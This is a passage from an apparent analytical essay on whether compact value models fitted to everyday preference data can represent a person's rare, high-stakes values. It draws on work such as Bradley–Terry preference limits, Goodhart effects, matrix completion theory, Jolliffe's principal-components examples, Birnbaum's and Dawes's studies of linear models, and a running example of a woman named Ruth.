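A high share of variance explained would therefore be strong evidence here. A model that picks the wrong option at a stake of 1,000 must miss the true difference by at least 1,000, which adds at least a million to the squared error. The squared differences in all 10,000 choices sum to about ten million, so a model that explained 95% of that would leave only half a million unexplained. That is too little for even one mistake on a rare choice, though the model could still be wrong on every ordinary choice. Squared error gives more weight to the largest stakes than regret does, so step 2 of the argument for trusting the model would be much stronger if the 95% referred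 to true values and the rare choices were in the data.

In practice, preference data usually leave out high-stakes choices or don't record their stakes. One reason the stakes are missing is that most preference data consist of yes-or-no choices. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares two improvements to a chatbot's answers: correcting a spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements equal importance.

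In principle, the model could infer the size of a stake from how often people choose against it, but this works only for small differences. With a lead of four points, the losing option still wins about one time in 55. With a lead of ten, it wins about one time in 22,000, and no dataset repeats a question often enough to tell ten points from a thousand. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) makes the related point that widely spread scores push the probabilities towards 0 or 1. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two answers. They also prove that no training method using only such comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer. For example, if one chatbot has two advantages worth 0.2 each and another has a single advantage worth 100, the first would win two comparisons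 to one.

A medical chatbot can score highly on clinicians' preferences and still often fail seriously. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two chatbot answers without knowing which models had written them. The clinicians also rated the answers for harmlessness. The model with the highest preference score, GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing rating for harmlessness 18% of the time, while the model in third place received one 5% of the time. The models faced different mixes of cases, so these rates don't show which model is safer. The failures were also concentrated in certain topics. Clinicians judged about 90% of answers about heart traces to be harmful or inaccurate, but almost none of those about general surgery.

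Bounded ratings reduce differences in stakes but don't eliminate them. For example, a low rating can mean that an answer was annoying or that it was dangerous. On a 100-point scale, if an ordinary choice involves a difference of ten points, no choice can involve a difference more than ten times as large. Reducing the thousandfold stakes in the example to tenfold lowers the rare choices' share of the squared variation from 99.9% to 9%.

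Standardising the scores can also remove differences in stakes. If an analyst rescales every choice to have the same spread, choosing a house counts as much as choosing a yoghurt. Rescaling by person does less harm because it keeps each person's large and small stakes in proportion. Whitfill and Slocum do this by dividing each labeller's values by that labeller's standard deviation, which puts different people on a common scale.

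Finally, the sample may not include any of the rare choices. If one choice in a thousand were of the rare kind, a random sample of 225 choices (the median per user in the Community Alignment test) would have an 80% chance of containing none. A sample would need about 3,000 choices to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Ruth's everyday choices are not even a random sample of her decisions.

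Better data can solve part of this problem. Whitfill and Slocum asked five labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labellers said this took them only 6% to 10% longer than choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method that infers the strength of each preference from how far annotators agreed. The method beat the Bradley–Terry baseline by three percentage points on a separate benchmark. Response time, which is easier to collect, was not a useful signal of strength on the same data.

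These results show that people can report stakes in a form that models can learn from, but they don't supply the missing high-stakes cases. The amounts in Whitfill and Slocum's data had thin tails, with few extreme values, as expected when the worst outcome is a useless answer from a chatbot. A model trained on them could learn that some bad answers matter more than others, but its training data would still include nothing like the sale of a house. A change in the cases can also weaken the link between accuracy and regret. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that a reward model's test accuracy predicted the regret of the chatbot trained on it less well when the test prompts differed from those in use.

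### Choosing the best of many options

So far the model has chosen between two options, but an assistant may have to search a long list, such as every house for sale in a city. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) explains why the option that scores highest on a good proxy is rarely the best one. For example, the fastest servers in tennis are very good players but not the very best, and the richest people tend to be clever but are not the cleverest.

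Lewis illustrates this with a toy model in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. Suppose ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence. They should be about average in conscientiousness, and with only ten of them, probably none is two standard deviations above average. About 500 people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and some of them will be that conscientious. Someone at +3 in intelligence and +2 in conscientiousness is richer than someone at +4 and 0. The most intelligent people are richer on average, but the richest person probably comes from the larger group just below them. If wealth is plotted against intelligence, the points form an ellipse whose highest point lies to the left of its rightmost point.

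The effect grows with the number of options. In simulations from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, with a correlation of 0.9 and about 70 options, the top scorer is truly the best only half the time. For any correlation below 1, that chance eventually falls towards 1/n, the chance of picking the best of n options at random.

This result is consistent with the jointly normal case, in which the model was almost never wrong about large differences, because both follow from the same assumptions. Noise almost never reverses the order of two options three standard deviations apart. In a list of 70 houses, however, the best few are close together, so noise easily changes which comes first. The stake in choosing between the best and second-best house is therefore small, even if both are expensive.

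The expected loss is therefore modest. The best of 70 houses is on average 2.38 standard deviations better than a typical one. The house that the model ranks first is on average 2.14 better, so Ruth would get 90% of the possible improvement even though the model finds the best house only half the time. As Lewis says, the top estimate is still the best bet. So if the errors are normal, "the tails come apart" is a weak objection to letting an assistant choose.

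The winning score may be too high, since an option can come first partly because the model has overrated it, an effect known as the winner's curse. If Ruth has to buy one of the 70 houses, this doesn't change which one she should choose. But if she could also stay where she is, an inflated score might lead the assistant to buy a house when she would rather not move.

The loss can be much larger if big errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a proxy score as true value plus an independent error. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, selecting for ever higher scores keeps raising the true value of the options chosen. If the error has heavier tails than the true value, the benefit eventually disappears, and the options with the most extreme scores are on average no better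 than a random pick, because error accounts for their high scores.

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chatbots and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is reassuring. But they also think the errors are probably not independent of true value, and they warn that weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often aren't. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that when developers train a chatbot against a reward model, errors among the highest-scoring answers cause most of the harm. Such a chatbot can look acceptable after light training and then get much worse as training continues.

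A longer search can therefore expose a gap in the model that would rarely matter in a choice between two ordinary options. If Ruth's data contain nothing about noise, her assistant's model might still be right about most pairs of flats. But flats above nightclubs are cheap and central, so the more listings the assistant searches, the more likely it is to rank such a flat first.

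## Finding what is lost when only a few factors are kept

Step 2 of the argument for trusting the model goes from a high share of variance explained to the conclusion that the factors leave out nothing important. In one precise sense, truncation does leave out as little as possible. Any table M is a sum of simple patterns:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each pattern combines a list of weights for the people (u) with a list of positions for the options (v), each scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. The pattern's singular value, σ, measures its size, and σ² is the amount of squared variation that the pattern reproduces. The patterns are ordered from largest to smallest. The trips table has only two, with singular values of 10 and about 4.9. Squaring these gives the 100 units of variation from the quiet factor and the 24 from the water factor.

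An analyst who keeps the first r patterns and drops the rest gets a table of rank r. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other table of that rank is closer to the original in total squared error. The remaining error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values.

A table can have a small total error and still have a large error in one cell. If the squared errors in a table of 10,000 cells add up to 10,000, every cell might be off by 1, or one cell might be off by 100 and the rest exactly right. The largest singular value the analyst dropped sets a tighter limit, since no cell can be off by more than that, but in a large table this limit can still be many times the size of a typical entry.

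### One attachment among 200,000 answers

A hypothetical table records 1,000 people's views on 200 issues. One shared factor adds +1 (for) or −1 (against) to each person's score on each issue, and each answer also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. For Ruth, one of the 1,000, the shared factor adds +1 on both selling her parents' house and renting it to strangers. Her attachment to the house lowers both scores by 7, so her true score on each issue is −6.

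| Part of the table | Sum of squares | Share of the total | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared factor | 200,000 | 80% | 447 |
| Noise | about 50,000 | 20% | about 23 |
| Ruth's attachment | 98 | 0.04% | 9.9 |

The shared factor has a singular value of √(1,000 × 200), or 447, and Ruth's attachment has one of √(7² + 7²), or 9.9. Noise also produces patterns by chance, and the strongest has a singular value of about 23, using the standard approximation 0.5 × (√1,000 + √200). Keeping only one factor therefore preserves the shared factor and drops Ruth's attachment. Keeping a second wouldn't help much, because it would be mostly noise.

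The analyst could not tell from the overall fit that anything is missing. The model explains 80% of the variance, and the unexplained part is about as large as noise alone would make it. The noise total varies by about 158 from one sample to the next, so an extra 98 is undetectable. The limit on the error in any single cell doesn't help either, because it allows an error of about 23 in a table where nearly every true score is 1 or −1.

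Ruth's two cells stand out when the residuals are examined individually. Each residual is about 7 units, or 14 standard deviations of the noise. Among 200,000 cells of pure noise, the largest residual would typically be between four and five standard deviations. An analyst who listed every residual above six standard deviations would find both of Ruth's cells, and noise would add a false alarm in only about one table in 2,500. The residuals stay large because the two cells barely distort the fit, shifting Ruth's estimated weight on the shared factor by only about 0.07.

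Calculating the fit for each person would also work. A typical person's squared residuals add up to about 50, give or take 5, while Ruth's add up to about 148. The model explains about 80% of the variation in most people's answers but only 54% in hers. Anyone judging a compact value model can ask for these figures, which take almost no work to calculate once the model exists.

A slip, such as misreading the scale, can produce a residual as large as a deeply held value does. Asking the question again will usually show which one caused it. The check also needs scores, because if the table recorded only whether each person was for or against, noise alone would put a typical person on the unexpected side of four or five issues. Ruth would be on the unexpected side of six or seven, but so would many others.

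Statisticians have methods that automatically separate a few large entries from a shared pattern. *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* (2009) studies tables that are the sum of a low-rank part and a sparse part, which is zero in most cells but can be arbitrarily large in the others. In *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010) also allow for small noise in every cell, so their problem is much like the one in Ruth's table. They prove that their method recovers the low-rank part with an error proportional to the noise, even if a fixed fraction of the cells contain arbitrarily large errors.

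These methods are meant to protect the shared pattern from bad data, as the word "errors" suggests. An engineer who used one to clean preference data might discard Ruth's attachment as corruption. But *Robust Principal Component Analysis?* notes that in some applications the sparse part is what the analyst wants. That may well be true for an assistant that acts for one person.

### Cells that nobody observed

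All of this assumes that Ruth answered the two questions. If each person is asked about 20 of the 200 issues, picked at random, there is an 81% chance that Ruth's 20 include neither of them. In that case, a Ruth with the attachment and a Ruth without it would give the same answers. Any method that uses only those answers must make the same prediction for both, and it will be wrong about one of them.

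This is consistent with well-known results in matrix completion, the study of how to fill in the missing cells of a table. *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization* (2008) proves that a low-rank table can often be recovered exactly from a small sample of its cells. The method is to choose, from all the tables that match the observed cells, the one whose singular values have the smallest sum. But if a table is zero everywhere except in one small corner, no method can recover it without seeing essentially every cell, so the proof has to exclude tables like Ruth's.

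The assumption that excludes such tables is called incoherence. Roughly, it requires every pattern to be spread across many people and many options. One of its conditions, for a table of rank r with n₁ rows and n₂ columns, is that no entry of u₁v₁ᵀ + … + uᵣvᵣᵀ is larger than

μ₁ · √(r / (n₁n₂))

where μ₁ should be small. In the example, the shared factor is spread perfectly evenly, so it satisfies the condition with μ₁ = 1, the lowest value possible. Ruth's attachment, taken as a pattern of its own, occupies two cells and needs μ₁ = 316. *The Power of Convex Relaxation* (2009) shows that tables with a small value of a similar parameter need fewer observed cells. It also gives the extreme case, a pattern confined to one cell, whose size can be recovered only if that cell is in the sample.

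Incoherence is a sensible assumption for film ratings, where the aim is to fill in most of the table accurately, but applying it to Ruth's house means assuming that she has no such attachment.

The theorems also assume that the observed cells are a uniformly random sample, which Ruth's everyday choices are not.

Other people's answers can help only if those people share the value. If six of the 1,000 people had Ruth's attachment to their parents' homes, the pattern's singular value would be about 24, and a model with two factors could capture it. Ruth's answer about letting the house would then help predict her answer about selling it. If she had answered neither question, the model would have no evidence that she was one of the six. That evidence would have to come from outside the table, such as from a remark in an email or her answer to a direct question.

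### A theorem about accuracy in every cell

Udell and Townsend (2017), in *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?*, prove that large tables of a certain kind have low-rank approximations that are accurate in every cell. This is a good reply to the complaint that truncation controls only the total error. If tables of human preferences are of that kind, a compact model need not lose anyone's unusual values.

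In their setting, each person has a list of hidden traits α, each option has a list of hidden traits β, and the entry in the table is some function f(α, β), which need not be a weighted sum. The traits must stay within fixed limits, and f must be bounded and very smooth, with derivatives that grow at most exponentially with their order. A second version of the theorem allows f to consist of a finite number of smooth pieces.

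For a table with m rows and n columns, and any ε between 0 and 1, there is then an approximation of rank at most

r = 8 · log(m + n + 1) · (1 + 2(C_u + C_v + 1) / ε)²

rounded up, that is off by no more than ε times the largest value of f in any cell. C_u and C_v are constants that depend on f and on the traits but not on the size of the table.

The proof first uses a Taylor expansion of f to write each entry as the product of two extremely long lists of numbers, one for the person and one for the option. It then uses the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about mapping points into fewer dimensions, to show that much shorter lists give nearly the same products. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of people and options.

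Udell and Townsend concluded that the rank grows slowly no matter how many genres or topics lie behind the data. They called this bad news for researchers who look for meaning in low rank, because a table of film ratings could be close to low rank even if tastes in film don't reduce to a few genres. Similarly, a good low-rank fit doesn't establish that a person's values are simple. But the theorem, if it applied, would also be a reason to trust the fit in unusual cells.

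Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, found a mistake in the interpretation. The proof is valid, but the bound depends on how many hidden traits generate the data, because C_u and C_v grow at least as fast as that number raised to its own power. With ten traits, they are above ten billion. Budzinskiy reduced the growth to exponential but could not remove it.

He also identified three narrower classes of function for which the number of traits doesn't matter. In one, the entry depends only on the inner product of the two lists of traits, which is the sum of each person trait multiplied by the matching option trait. In another, it depends only on the distance between the lists. The third consists of certain kernels, which are standard measures of similarity in machine learning. Udell and Townsend's simulation, with 1,000 traits, did show ranks growing slowly because the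 way they drew the traits made their function depend only on the inner product.

Ruth's attachment fits the original conditions badly. Someone else could match her on every everyday trait but have parents who rented their home. The two would differ by 7 units on the house, so f would have to jump between two nearly identical people. Adding a trait for attachment to the house, and another for each attachment anyone else has, could keep f smooth. But the number of traits would then be enormous, which is the case Budzinskiy's correction concerns. Giving each unusual person a separate smooth piece has a similar problem, because the constants add up across the pieces.

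One could instead suppose that true preferences work like a compact value model, multiplying weights by positions, but with as many traits as necessary. This is the simplest of Budzinskiy's favourable cases, but his bound on the number of factors needed is still large. With an ε of 0.1, it is 21,713 for a table of 100,000 people by 100,000 options, and 38,291 for a billion of each. These are upper limits, and a real table may need far fewer factors, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that five or 20 will be enough.

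Udell and Townsend's bound is uninformative for the table of 1,000 people and 200 issues. Even with C_u and C_v set to zero and an ε of one half, the bound is 1,419, but a table with 200 columns cannot have a rank above 200. They note that the theorem is interesting only for sufficiently large tables.

A good approximation can also exist without the fitting method finding it. In the example, the shared factor plus Ruth's attachment gives a rank-two table that is accurate in every cell. Truncation to two factors doesn't produce that table, because it minimises total squared error, and keeping a pattern of noise reduces that total more than keeping Ruth's attachment does. According to Udell and Townsend, finding the lowest rank that achieves a given accuracy in every cell is probably NP-hard, which would mean that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. A developer who cites their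 theorem to defend a model fitted by truncation would still have to check the residuals to show that the model is accurate in the unusual cells.

### Small components that predict well

Ruth's attachment is specific to her, but a component on which everybody varies a little can also matter more than its share of the variance suggests. The classic evidence comes from regression, where analysts often replace many related predictors with a few principal components. By 1982, several textbooks and papers recommended keeping the components with large variance and deleting the rest. Jolliffe's *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (1982) gives four examples in which this rule would have deleted important components.

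| What the regression predicted | Predictors | Important small components | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chemical engineering outcome | 9 | Eighth | 0.06% |
| Onset date of the monsoon | 10 | Tenth (third most important) | Under 1% |
| An economic outcome | 6 | Fourth and fifth | 0.25% and 0.04% |
| Height of the cloud base at Cardiff Airport | Several climate variables | Last (most important) | 0.4% |

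The cloud example shows why this happens. Two of the predictors are the air temperature at the surface and the dewpoint, the temperature at which that air would be saturated with water. They usually rise and fall together, so most of their variation is in their sum, which is high on warm days and low on cold ones. But cloud height depends on humidity, and so on the small difference between them. An analyst who kept only the sum would forecast cloud height poorly, even though the sum summarizes the weather data very well.

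The method finds the directions in which the predictors vary most without using the outcome. In a compact value model, the everyday choices correspond to the temperatures. The factors that best summarise what people buy, watch and book need not be the ones that determine what they would do with a parent's house.

Jolliffe chose his examples to refute a rule, so they don't show how often the rule fails. He thought such cases might be rather common. But he also mentioned two older, better-known examples in which only the large components mattered, and suspected that these had helped the rule spread.

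### Single questionnaire items and broad traits

Personality research gives a better idea of how much is usually lost, because it compares broad and narrow measures across many outcomes. Most studies describe a person by the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each trait summarizes many questionnaire items, much as a factor summarizes many choices. Each item may also measure something narrower, which researchers call a nuance.

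In *The finer details?*, Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues (2022) used data from 6,126 American adults who had answered 60 items and reported on matters such as their health, relationships and any criminal behaviour. The researchers predicted 53 outcomes in three ways: from the five traits, from 15 narrower traits called facets, and from all 60 items entered separately. They fitted each model on two thirds of the people, using a form of regression that shrinks unreliable weights, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

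*Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions* (Seeboth and Mõttus, 2018) compared the Big Five with 50 items in 8,719 British participants. *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality* (Revelle, 2022) reports a similar comparison for ten outcomes.

| Variance explained in people not used for fitting | Five traits | Facets | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewart and colleagues, 53 outcomes (mean) | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% |
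| Seeboth and Mõttus, 40 outcomes (mean) | 4.2% | not tested | 5.5% |
| Revelle, 10 outcomes (median) | 4.2% | 5.9% | 9.7% |

The items predicted better than the broad traits in every comparison, and in the largest they were the best predictors of 51 of the 53 outcomes. These figures are for whole sets of items, and no single item predicts much alone. The five items most closely related to criminal behaviour, which included arguing with people and leaving a mess, correlated with it at only 0.20 to 0.27. *Nuanced HEXACO*, a meta-analysis of such narrow traits, also reports that they typically improve the prediction of life outcomes.

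Some outcomes were almost the same as the items, which could explain why the items predicted better than the traits. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, for instance, that an item about being temperamental resembles an outcome measure about sudden changes of mood. But the British study had no direct overlap of this kind, and most of its associations were with outcomes measured five years after the personality items. The items still explained about 30% more variance than the traits. Both explained much less variance in that study, so overlap probably does raise the absolute figures.

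Stewart and colleagues also removed from each item the part that the broad traits and facets could predict. The remainders explained 20.0% of the variance in the outcomes, hardly less than the original items. The researchers suggest that the items' unique content may supply nearly all of the predictive power, including that of the broad traits. This seems too strong, because they left each item out of the scores used to adjust it, so the 60 remainders together may still contain most of the information in the 60 original answers. The simple comparison between traits and items is better evidence.

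On that comparison, describing a person with five broad traits instead of 60 numbers lost only about a fifth of the predictive power. That loss might be acceptable for an assistant that makes many ordinary decisions, particularly if asking 60 questions would annoy people.

For some outcomes, however, the loss can be larger than the average over all 53. Stewart and colleagues cite an earlier study in which facets explained over 400% more of the variation in body mass index than the broad traits did. In another study they cite, the link between neuroticism and body mass came from two items about eating. Someone using the broad trait would have concluded that anxious people tend to be heavier, when the relevant difference was in how people eat.

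More detail doesn't always help. For some outcomes, including heart disease and substance abuse, none of the models explained even 3% of the variance at any level. Wrong predictions about such outcomes could have serious consequences. The items may not have covered the right things, since the questionnaire's designers chose them to measure the Big Five and removed those that seemed to measure anything else.

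### Small components in models of chatbot preferences

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for small but useful components in preferences between chatbot answers, using a method they call Decomposed Reward Models.

1. A fixed network turns each answer into an embedding, as in LoRe.
2. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, the computer subtracts the embedding of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one.
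3. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes a separate scoring rule, or head, that gives every answer a number.
4. To adapt to a new user, the computer gives each head a weight according to how well it predicts a few of that user's choices.

A network that produces 2,048 numbers per answer gives 2,048 heads. Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 on comparisons that involved particular attributes, and compared the best result with that of a single scoring rule trained on the same data in the usual way. The table shows the results for the smaller of their two reward models.

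| Attribute | One trained rule | Best of 100 heads | Position of the best head |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes together | 71.4% | 73.5% | 1st |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 10th and 27th |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 13th |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 13th |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 35th |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 10th |

Although the first component was the best overall, an analyst who kept only that one would have dropped the best predictor of every attribute in the table. Jolliffe described this pattern, and here it appears in data from the kind of system an assistant might use.

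The scores in the third column are too high, though, because each is the best of 100 attempts on a small sample. Each attribute had only a little over 80 comparisons. If 100 independent heads were no better than chance, the best would still score about 64% on that many comparisons. If they all had a true accuracy of 70%, the best would score about 83%, slightly more than the winning head for storytelling. The result for humour is too high for luck to explain, but luck may account for a good part of some of the others.

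In a fairer test, the computer weighted the heads itself, using five comparisons for each attribute. Luo and colleagues ran the same procedure with heads that pointed in random directions.

| Network that supplied the embeddings | One trained rule | Random heads | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B reward model | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| Llama3-8B reward model | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
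| Gemma-2-9B language model | 74.6% | 63.0% | 79.6% |

For the two reward models, the table shows the better of two kinds of random head. The principal components beat the random heads each time, so they contain something useful. But with the smallest network, random heads achieved nearly three quarters of the improvement. Much of the benefit there came from having many different scoring rules and a few examples to choose between them, rather than from these particular components.

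The order of the components reflects how much variance in text embeddings each one explains, not how much it matters to people. Two answers can differ greatly in length, tone and layout when the reader hardly cares which one they get. But replies to the buyer of Ruth's house that differ only in whether they accept the offer could have quite similar embeddings, and a component that captured that difference could rank low. The attributes in the tests are kinds of request, such as a request for humour, so the results don't show that a small component captures what matters to any one person.

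Keeping more components has drawbacks too. Luo and colleagues found that accuracy stopped improving beyond about 100 heads. With only three examples to learn from, fewer heads sometimes did better, probably because three examples were too few to show which of the other heads deserved weight. Even if one of the lower components captured Ruth's feelings about the house, the assistant would need at least one choice of hers that depended on those feelings to weight that component correctly.

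## Testing the fitted rule outside the range of everyday cases

Even a model that includes every relevant factor needs a rule for combining them. A compact value model uses a weighted sum, in which one more unit of a factor changes the score by the same amount regardless of the levels of the other factors. People's values may not combine factors this way, and ordinary choices may not reveal the difference.

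### A good fit from the wrong formula

Birnbaum (1973), in *The Devil Rides Again*, warned psychologists against comparing models by how well their predictions correlate with the data. Some researchers fitted an additive and a multiplicative model to each person's judgements, and took the one with the higher correlation as the better account of how that person thinks. Birnbaum constructed two noise-free datasets for which this method picks the wrong model.

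In the first set, a score depends on two cues. Birnbaum suggested that the score might be a clinician's rating of neuroticism based on two test scores, but the same numbers could describe how willing Ruth is to do someone a favour. The first cue would then be the payment on offer, and the second would be how close she is to the person asking. The rows for closeness 1 to 3 are Birnbaum's data. The two rows for closeness 6, which might represent a member of Ruth's family, extend his data and are not in his paper.

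| Closeness | Pay 1 | Pay 2 | Pay 3 | Pay 4 | Pay 5 | Pay 6 | Pay 7 | Pay 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 18 | 21 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 33 | 36 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| 3 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
| 6, true score | 40 | 38 | 36 | 34 | 32 | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| 6, additive model | 26 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 40 |

The true scores all follow one formula, where X₁ is the payment and X₂ the closeness:

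Y = 30 + (X₁ − 6)(4 − X₂)

The additive model that best fits Birnbaum's 24 scores is

Y = 27 + 2(X₁ − 4.5) + 1.5(X₂ − 2)

Its predictions correlate .930 with the data and explain 87% of the variance. Of the 268 pairs of favours with different scores, it puts 249 (93%) in the right order. The form of the multiplicative model that researchers then used correlates only .899, even though a multiplicative rule generated the data. That form requires payment to have no effect when closeness is zero, but in these data payment has no effect when closeness is 4.

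At closeness 6 the additive model gets every comparison wrong. It predicts that Ruth would be keenest on the favour with the largest payment (a score of 40) and least keen on the one with the smallest (26). Her true scores are the reverse, 26 and 40, because a large payment from her family puts her off. A held-out test on more strangers and friends would not reveal this error, since accuracy there would stay at about 93%.

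The rows of the original data, viewed separately, hint that the effects of pay and closeness are not additive. One more unit of pay adds three points at closeness 1, two at closeness 2 and one at closeness 3. Birnbaum recommended plotting a line for each row and checking whether the lines are parallel, as an additive model requires. The check works when the data include each level of pay at each level of closeness. Everyday choices rarely cover all these combinations, and Birnbaum pointed out that some ways of collecting data make such a plot impossible.

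A developer could respond by adding the product of pay and closeness as a third factor. A compact value model can include this product, and the neural network that scores an answer's text might learn it on its own. The new model would fit Birnbaum's data perfectly, but it still might not predict Ruth's response to her family. Suppose payment stops mattering to her beyond closeness 4, so every favour for her family scores 30. This rule also fits all 24 scores perfectly. Only data about family, or some other knowledge of Ruth, could show which rule is right.

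Birnbaum's second set of data has the opposite problem. Two cues, such as a job's income and how interesting it is, take the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and each doubling of either cue makes the job one point more attractive. The two effects add together, but the multiplicative model correlates .998 with the data and the linear model .933. The linear model does worse because it assumes that each extra unit of a cue adds the same amount of attractiveness.

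That assumption matters more outside the sampled range. By Birnbaum's formula, a job with 64 on income and 1 on interest scores 20, and a job with 16 on both scores 22. The linear model predicts about 31 and 23, so it would wrongly choose the dull, high-paying job for Ruth. The multiplicative model ranks this and every other pair correctly because its predictions, like Birnbaum's scores, rise with the total number of doublings. If an assistant only has to choose, a wrong formula does no harm as long as it ranks the options correctly.

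### Why simple weights usually predict well

A large body of evidence supports making predictions by adding up cues. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes compared human judges with "improper" linear models, whose weights were not fitted to the outcome. In the simplest version, the analyst standardises each cue, decides whether high or low values are good, and weights all the cues equally. The table shows how well each method's predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

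| Prediction task | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | .28 | .34 | .46 |
| Students' grades, with judges from Illinois | .33 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, with judges from Oregon | .37 | .60 | .57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .48 | .38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .97 | not reported |

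Equal weights predicted better than the average judge in every comparison, and better than regression in three of the four tasks where Dawes reported both. Random weights did about as well as models fitted to the judges' own decisions, if each weight had the right sign. Dawes reported that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per cue before its weights predict new cases better than equal ones. This is a good argument for using a crude model when an assistant has just met its user.

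Dawes argues that linear models work when each cue has a "conditionally monotone" relationship with the outcome, meaning that a higher value on the cue predicts a better outcome whatever the other cues are. A sum of the cues then moves in the same direction as the outcome when any one cue changes, even if the true formula isn't a sum. In the ellipse experiment, for example, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by scoring it on size, eccentricity and greyness, multiplying the scores in pairs and adding the three products. An equally weighted sum of the scores still correlated .97 with this value, because raising any of the scores raises the value.

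Birnbaum's first example breaks this condition, because more pay makes a favour more attractive when strangers or friends ask but less attractive when family do. Even when the condition holds, equal weights can give the wrong answer in extreme cases. The ellipse formula gives a value of 48 for scores of 4, 4 and 4, but only 25 for scores of 12, 1 and 1. Adding the scores with equal weights ranks the second set higher, with a total of 14 against 12.

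The exact weights matter little for a related reason. Dawes gives the example of two models, X + 2Y and 2X + Y. The first weights Y twice as heavily as X and the second does the reverse, but their predictions correlate .80 if X and Y are uncorrelated. So an assistant that has Ruth's weights somewhat wrong may still choose well for her.

But Dawes limits this result to cues that aren't negatively correlated. If the correlation between X and Y is ρ, and both have the same variance, the correlation between the two models is

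(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

This is .93 when ρ is .5, .50 when ρ is −.5, and zero when ρ is −.8. Negative correlations are typical of hard choices. If one house is cheaper, larger and closer to work, it ranks first under almost any sensible weights. Once Ruth has discarded the houses that are worse in every way, the ones left tend to be good in one respect because they are bad in another, and her exact weights start to matter.

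Dawes also describes a high-stakes case in which adding up equally weighted criteria worked well. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, had policymakers name the criteria they cared about: stopping an attacker, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts rated each bullet on all three. With equal weights, the researchers found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the one in use and was less likely to injure people, and all parties accepted it. But this worked only after people had said directly what mattered. Dawes thought that choosing the criteria was the part that needed human expertise, and the criteria in a compact value model usually have to be inferred from past choices.

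### Predicting outcomes and predicting values

Dawes mostly checked predictions against outcomes, such as grades and diagnoses. A judge can be wrong about a student's grades, so a model of the judge can outperform the judge by applying the same policy more consistently. When an assistant predicts Ruth's values, the standard is instead what she would want after careful thought. A model might correct a careless choice of hers by drawing on her more considered ones, but if its prediction differs from that standard, the model is wrong, however consistent it is.

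One of Dawes's examples comes close to a person's own values. He and a colleague predicted how happy couples were from their rate of lovemaking minus their rate of fighting. Only two of the 30 couples who reported being happily married argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. In later studies, the correlation with self-rated happiness was .40 among 27 people in Oregon and .81 among 28 couples in Texas. So a very crude formula can partly predict how people rate something as important to them as their marriage, but these studies didn't test whether it could predict what they would give up to save it.

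The success of linear models also doesn't show how people decide. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared linear rules with simpler ones for choosing between two options on three cues. Under one simple rule, take-the-best, a person chooses by the most informative cue and uses the others only if the options tie on it. The rules often made the same prediction, but they disagreed in 8% to 30% of cases. Their performance differed less when the cues were correlated or the outcomes were noisy.

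Everyday preference data tend to be noisy, so they may not show whether Ruth adds up her reasons or lets the most important one decide. The two rules can give very different predictions when her most important reason conflicts with all her lesser ones. Hogarth and Karelaia note that people often avoid trade-offs because they find them intellectually and emotionally difficult.

### Values that people refuse to trade

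A weighted-sum model that includes money predicts that a person would sell anything for a high enough offer. Suppose the model gives Ruth's mother's ring 50 points and every $1,000 one point. It then predicts that Ruth would sell the ring for anything over $50,000. Raising the ring's value raises the price, but no finite value makes the model predict that she would refuse every offer.

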